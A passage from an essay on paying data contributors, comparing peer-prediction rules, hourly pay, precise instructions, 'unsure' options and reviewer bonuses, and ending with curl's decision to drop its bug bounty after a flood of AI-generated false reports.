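Both rules assume that everyone's data comes from the same source, so a contributor whose data is honest but different will lose money. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the expected penalty grows with the square of the true difference between the two sources.

The loss can also be large under the other rule. If all of Ana's dialect posts score higher on one feature than anyone else's posts, none of hers score below the randomly chosen item, while the share of other people's posts below it could be anything from 0 to 1. Her average loss on that feature is then about a third. An honest contributor with 500 ordinary posts would lose about 0.0003, and the contributor who padded real questions with fakes lost 0.0011. Real data would rarely differ this much on every feature, but Ana could easily earn less than someone who invents half of an ordinary dataset.

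A requester could avoid this by comparing Ana only with other people who collect posts in the dialect. The requester would have to know which contributors belong together before seeing their data, and each group would need at least two members. If contributors choose their own group, someone with fabricated data could claim to belong to a small one, where there are few people to compare them with.

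The choice of features also matters, and Clinton and colleagues say there is no single best way to choose them. Features that capture vocabulary would penalise a dialect, while features that capture only topic might not detect it. For written examples, the rule also depends on most other contributors being honest. If most of them paste in answers from the same language model, an honest writer's examples will differ from the rest and earn less.

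## Changing the pay terms, the instructions and the reviewer's role

A requester can give contributors less reason to game a job by changing the job itself instead of looking for a better payment formula. The requester can pay for time, write clearer instructions, let contributors report that an item doesn't fit, or pay someone to look for mistakes. These measures are mostly easier to explain to contributors than peer prediction, but each one creates a new way to earn money without doing the work.

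### Paying for time or for a careful attempt

In the earlier example of rating posts, contributors who answered honestly earned $28.50 an hour on familiar items and $8.40 on unusual ones. If the requester instead pays $24 an hour and never rejects anything, they earn the same on both and can spend five minutes on a puzzling post without losing money. But someone who leaves the post open while doing another job also earns $24 an hour, plus the pay for the other job.

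*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) warns that paying by time gives workers an incentive to inflate their hours. Even honest workers are likely to overestimate their working time by 38%, according to research cited in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023). *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* proposes limiting how long a worker can view each picture, but not how long they take to submit an answer. This prevents workers from inflating their time, but it could also cut short their work on unusual pictures, which need a longer look.

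A common compromise is to base a piece rate on a target hourly wage. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project that paid $6.25 for labelling 40 tweets, which was meant to take no more than 15 minutes. That comes to at least $25 an hour, and was partly intended to reduce the pressure to rush. It may do so for people who only need a certain income each day. But workers can still raise their hourly pay by rushing, since one who finishes in five minutes earns $75 an hour.

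Requesters can also pay for any careful attempt, even if they don't use the result. For *POQue* (2022), a dataset about events in stories, researchers discarded the work of 26 people. They judged that 10 had obviously acted in bad faith and 16 had tried but kept misreading the instructions despite repeated feedback. They paid everyone who seemed to have tried, including those 16, who would have earned nothing for this work if pay had depended on acceptance.

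The acceptance test then becomes "good faith", and a contributor can pass it by looking careful, which is easy with a language model. *POQue* examined each worker's first 10 to 30 answers closely, but a worker could answer 30 items carefully and the rest carelessly. Workers still risked losing future tasks, because *POQue* barred those who didn't improve.

Removing the fear of rejection may also make honest people less careful. In the proofreading experiment described earlier, workers who were almost certain of payment found 1.5 fewer typos. Paying for time therefore seems most useful where wrong answers are likely to pass review, and least useful where the main problem is laziness.

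### Precise rules and a bonus for accuracy

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested instructions and pay together. They asked 307 people from Prolific to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for wheelchair users. One group had precise rules: no steps, no doorstep higher than 2 cm, and a handrail on every ramp. A second had incomplete rules, which left out the handrail and the exact height. A third had only a general standard, that wheelchair users must be able to get in without another person's help.

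Everyone earned £4.50. Some people in each group could earn another £3 if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct. The last column of the table shows the time per image divided by the accuracy.

| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per image | Seconds per correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise rules | 85.6% | 2.95 | 3.45 |
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 | 3.42 |
| Bonus available | 80.1% | 3.14 | 3.92 |
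| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 | 3.16 |

The precise rules slowed people down, but the time per correct label stayed about the same. The bonus was much worse value. Someone who is right 80% of the time has about a 68% chance of winning it, so the requester would pay an average of about £2 for roughly two more correct labels, or about £1 each, compared with base pay of 4.5p per image. Laux and colleagues also conclude that rules were the cheaper way to raise accuracy, though they didn't count the cost of writing them.

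The bonus made a statistically significant difference only among people with the precise rules, who reached about 87%. This makes sense if money can't help people who don't know what counts as correct. But each combination of instructions and pay had only about 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in the other groups.

The comparison also favours the precise rules because the researchers used them to decide the correct answers, so the rules helped partly by telling people what was in the answer key. Someone given the general standard might reasonably think that a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without a handrail, but the researchers would mark that answer wrong. The incomplete rules raised accuracy only to 76.8%, so most of the precise rules' gain seems to have come from the details that the incomplete rules left out.

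Laux and colleagues reply that people with the precise rules still made mistakes, and that differing interpretations of accessibility are undesirable, which is fair for a building code. They accept that rules can be harmful when a requester wants a range of views, and that experts may do better with a general standard that lets them use their knowledge.

Precise rules should at least reduce guessing about what a client wants. But nobody in this experiment could earn more by giving an answer they thought was wrong, so the experiment measured mistakes rather than gaming.

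### Making unusual cases worth reporting

An "unsure" or "does not fit" option lets contributors answer honestly when no label is right, but it is hard to decide how much to pay for it. In the earlier example, giving an unusual post the expected answer earns 90 cents on average. A contributor who has read the post and can't decide will choose "unsure" only if it pays more than 90 cents.

But a contributor can click "unsure" without reading the post. If that takes six seconds, it uses 2 cents' worth of their time, while an honest answer to a familiar post is worth 55 cents after subtracting time. Any payment above 57 cents for "unsure" therefore makes clicking it on every post more profitable than doing the work, so no single rate solves both problems.

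Gold questions can help, because they are usually clear cases in which "unsure" is the wrong answer. If "unsure" pays 95 cents, clicking it without reading the post is worth 38 cents more than answering a familiar post honestly. If one post in 20 is a gold question, a penalty of $7.60 for each wrong "unsure" cancels that gain. A requester who can't charge that much could limit how often each person may choose "unsure", though this would be unfair to anyone who gets many difficult posts.

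Asking for an explanation also makes the option harder to abuse. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators who describe a video with no clear subject have to note that it has none, or explain how the subject changes. A reviewer can check this by watching the video. The project didn't compare this policy with one that lacked the option, so the policy's effect on the data is unknown.

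Another option is to pay a bonus for rare cases. In the example of coded insults, contributors earn $1 for matching a peer, so someone who sees an insult can expect 37 cents for reporting it and 63 cents for denying it. An extra 70 cents for matching on "yes" would make reporting the insult pay slightly more than denying it.

That would still not be enough to make people read the posts. If reading a post takes 10 cents' worth of a contributor's time, the bonus has to be about $4.60 before careful work pays better than always saying "no". Honest contributors would then earn an average of about $1.03 a post, but contributors who all said "yes" to everything would earn $5.60 a post. The requester would need to check some of the posts that both contributors marked as insults. This should take little work, because two honest contributors would agree on an insult in only about 25 of every 1,000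 posts.

Quotas are riskier. If 2% of posts are sarcastic and the requester demands five sarcastic posts from every 100, an honest contributor will find about two and have to mislabel three. A quota makes more sense when contributors write the examples or can keep searching until they find enough.

Finally, a requester can keep every answer in the dataset instead of only the majority answer. This protects rare views from filtering, but contributors will still hide them if their pay depends on agreement. If every answer earns the same, people can click at random. Suppose one contributor in ten does so on a yes-or-no question about whether a post is insulting. About 5% of the answers to a harmless post will be "yes", and the post will look like one in which 5% of people recognised a coded insult.

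*CRACKS* (2024), a dataset of underground geological faults, used a bonus that may help here. Annotators who labelled all 400 images earned at least $71.20, plus $1 for each batch in which their consistency score passed a threshold. The score seems to have measured consistency with their own earlier labels. Someone with an unusual but steady view could earn the bonus and someone who clicked at random probably couldn't, but someone who applied the same shortcut every time could also earn it.

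### Paying reviewers to find errors

A reviewer on a flat fee can save time by approving everything. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam paid outsiders for finding errors after its release, but a requester can also include payment for finding errors in a reviewer's normal wage.

Cen and colleagues did this in their video project. A model drafts a description, an annotator explains what is wrong with it, and the model revises it. A reviewer then checks the result and corrects any remaining mistakes. Work comes in sets of ten videos with five descriptions each, and the annotator's accuracy determines what both the annotator and the reviewer earn.

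| Annotator's accuracy | Annotator earns | Reviewer earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% on every task | $35 | $15 | $50 |
| At least 70% on every task | $30 | $20 | $50 |
| A task at 70% or below | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| A task at 50% or below | $20 | $30 | $50 |
| A task at 30% or below | $15 | $35 | $50 |

Annotators can appeal corrections, and managers audit reviewers at random. A reviewer who makes major mistakes has to redo the set, and three such incidents lead to suspension.

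The annotator and reviewer always receive $50 in total, so they can't raise their combined pay by lying about accuracy. If a reviewer passes work that was only 50% accurate, the annotator gains $15 and the reviewer loses $15. But they can still gain by not working. An annotator spends about 15 minutes on each video, or two and a half hours on a set. The next table assumes that reviewing a set takes an hour and that both people value their time at $12 an hour. It shows their pay minus the value of their time, before any penalties.

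| What happens | Annotator | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Both work honestly and the set is accurate | $5 | $3 |
| The annotator works honestly and the reviewer approves without looking | $5 | $15 |
| The annotator works honestly and the reviewer adds needless corrections | $0 | $8 |
| Neither does any work and the reviewer approves everything | $35 | $15 |

A reviewer earns more by approving work without looking than by checking it honestly, unless the work is bad. The bonus for finding errors covers an hour's checking only if some task is at most 50% accurate. The bonus is therefore a weaker incentive when the annotators are good, and the project has to rely on audits or reviewers' own standards to keep them checking. Collusion is even more tempting because annotators with three good sets in a row may become reviewers, a reward on top of the $50.

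A reviewer who makes needless corrections gains $5 at the annotator's expense. If getting caught means losing the $5 and spending another hour on the set, needless corrections become unprofitable once the chance of getting caught exceeds 29%. The annotator has a reason to appeal only if it takes less than 25 minutes, because 25 minutes of their time is worth $5.

The review stage seems to have helped. A model trained on the critiques from before review picked the better of two descriptions 73.1% of the time, compared with 89.8% for one trained on the reviewed critiques. This supports having a second check, but it doesn't show that the pay rule helped, because no reviewers worked for a flat fee as a comparison. Cen and colleagues also chose their annotators through several exams and trained them for up to three months, so a similar rule might work less well with anonymous workers.

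The rule suits facts that anyone can check, such as whether the camera moved left. It could do harm if applied to preferences, because a reviewer paid for corrections would have a reason to call any unusual choice a mistake, including the nurse's rejection of a dangerous dose.

### Does payment crowd out interest?

Santy and colleagues argue that requesters rely too much on external incentives, and that payment gradually *crowds out* intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. As people lose interest, requesters offer more money and tighten control, which makes the work even less interesting. Contributors then look for shortcuts such as language models.

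The argument rests largely on older psychology research. In a 1973 experiment, Lepper and colleagues promised some preschool children who already liked drawing a reward for it. Once the rewards stopped, these children spent less time drawing by choice than children who had received no reward or an unexpected one. The drawings they made for the reward were also slightly worse. One explanation, from Bem (1972), is that people infer their motives from their own behaviour, so a child who has drawn for a prize concludes that prizes are the reason to draw. Another, which Santy and colleagues trace to Deci (1971), is that rewards can make a free choice feel like an obligation.

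This may apply only partly to data work. The children enjoyed drawing before anyone rewarded them, while few people would label photographs of doorways for fun. Laux and colleagues cite several meta-analyses in which pay consistently improved performance on uninteresting work but had conflicting effects on interesting work. Crowding out is therefore a more plausible worry for a specialist who enjoys inventing test questions than for someone labelling doorways.

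Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where unpaid people produce some of the best data available. But those people choose their own subjects, so a requester who needs 50,000 comparisons of tax advice can't count on finding enough volunteers interested in tax.

Paid contributors also need the income. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* reports a mean wage on Mechanical Turk of $3.13 an hour and a median of $1.77, and some people do crowd work full time. Higher pay improved the work in the proofreading experiment and improved it slightly in Laux and colleagues' study, but research is divided on whether paying above the minimum wage improves quality.

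Santy and colleagues accept that pay can increase effort, but they worry mainly about its long-term effects. Short experiments provide little evidence about those effects. Laux and colleagues' participants, for example, finished in under five minutes on average, which is too little time to lose interest in a job.

Santy and colleagues mainly suggest collecting data through games. Players of the ESP Game, launched in 2004, produced millions of image labels for free. But they earned points when two players typed the same word for a picture, so the game still rewarded agreement, though not with money. Santy and colleagues also know of no lasting data-collection game in machine learning. They suggest recognising contributors afterwards, so that the reward doesn't become the reason for taking part. This can work only while contributors don't expect recognition, which is difficult on a platform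 where they talk to each other.

### What happened when curl stopped paying

One requester, the software project curl, ended its reward altogether. curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. From April 2019 it ran a bug bounty for security flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, on his blog daniel.haxx.se, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg writes that the bounty led to 87 confirmed flaws and over $100,000 in rewards.

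More than 15% of reports used to describe real flaws, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Many of the rest were AI-generated and described flaws that didn't exist. Three or four people each spent at least half an hour checking every report, so if one report in 20 was real, the team spent at least 28 hours on false reports for every real one. The average reward was $1,220, so someone with even a 1% chance of getting it would earn about $12 on average for a few minutes' work. The reporting platform, HackerOne, lowered the reputation of people who sent bad reports, but they could open new accounts.

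The curl project stopped paying bounties for security reports at the end of January 2026. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, a study of how 67 open-source projects handle AI contributions, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) call curl the clearest example of rewards that encourage bad-faith reports. They quote its policy, which warns that bounties tempt people to invent security problems and so overload the project.

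After curl stopped paying for reports, the number it received at first fell substantially, but its move from HackerOne to GitHub may also have contributed to the drop. Curl returned to HackerOne in March without restoring the payments, and reports were soon arriving at twice the 2025 rate, according to daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure*. Most were much better than before. By October, invented reports had practically disappeared, Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026), although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI.

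This is weaker evidence against rewards than it seems, because AI tools improved a lot over the same months, which alone could explain why the reports became more accurate. Other projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no similar rise in reports during 2025, so money can't have been the only cause of curl's problem. Ending the reward also didn't reduce the team's workload for long. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the project began asking people to report minor flaws publicly in October 2026 because its maintainers were overloaded.

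The bounty had also worked as a bonus for rare cases, paying roughly $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a severe one. Researchers usually rated their findings several levels more severe than curl's team did. Reporters were still misjudging severity in October 2026, when there was no money to gain, so the earlier high ratings may not have been gaming.

Ending the reward had a cost for good-faith contributors. By late 2024 the bounty had paid 27 people, and five of them had earned 69% of the money. Stenberg acknowledged in 2025 that dropping the reward would make curl less attractive to some highly skilled professionals. Joshua Rogers, a well-known bug hunter, nevertheless thought dropping it was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. In a weekly email, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, said that since the bounty ended, no reporter had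 questioned the lack of a reward. However, anyone who left because of the change would have had little reason to write.

People may still report flaws in curl without payment because they use it, enjoy looking for flaws or want credit for finding them. Most people who label posts for a living have none of these reasons, so a requester who stopped paying them would lose the honest contributors as well as the dishonest ones.
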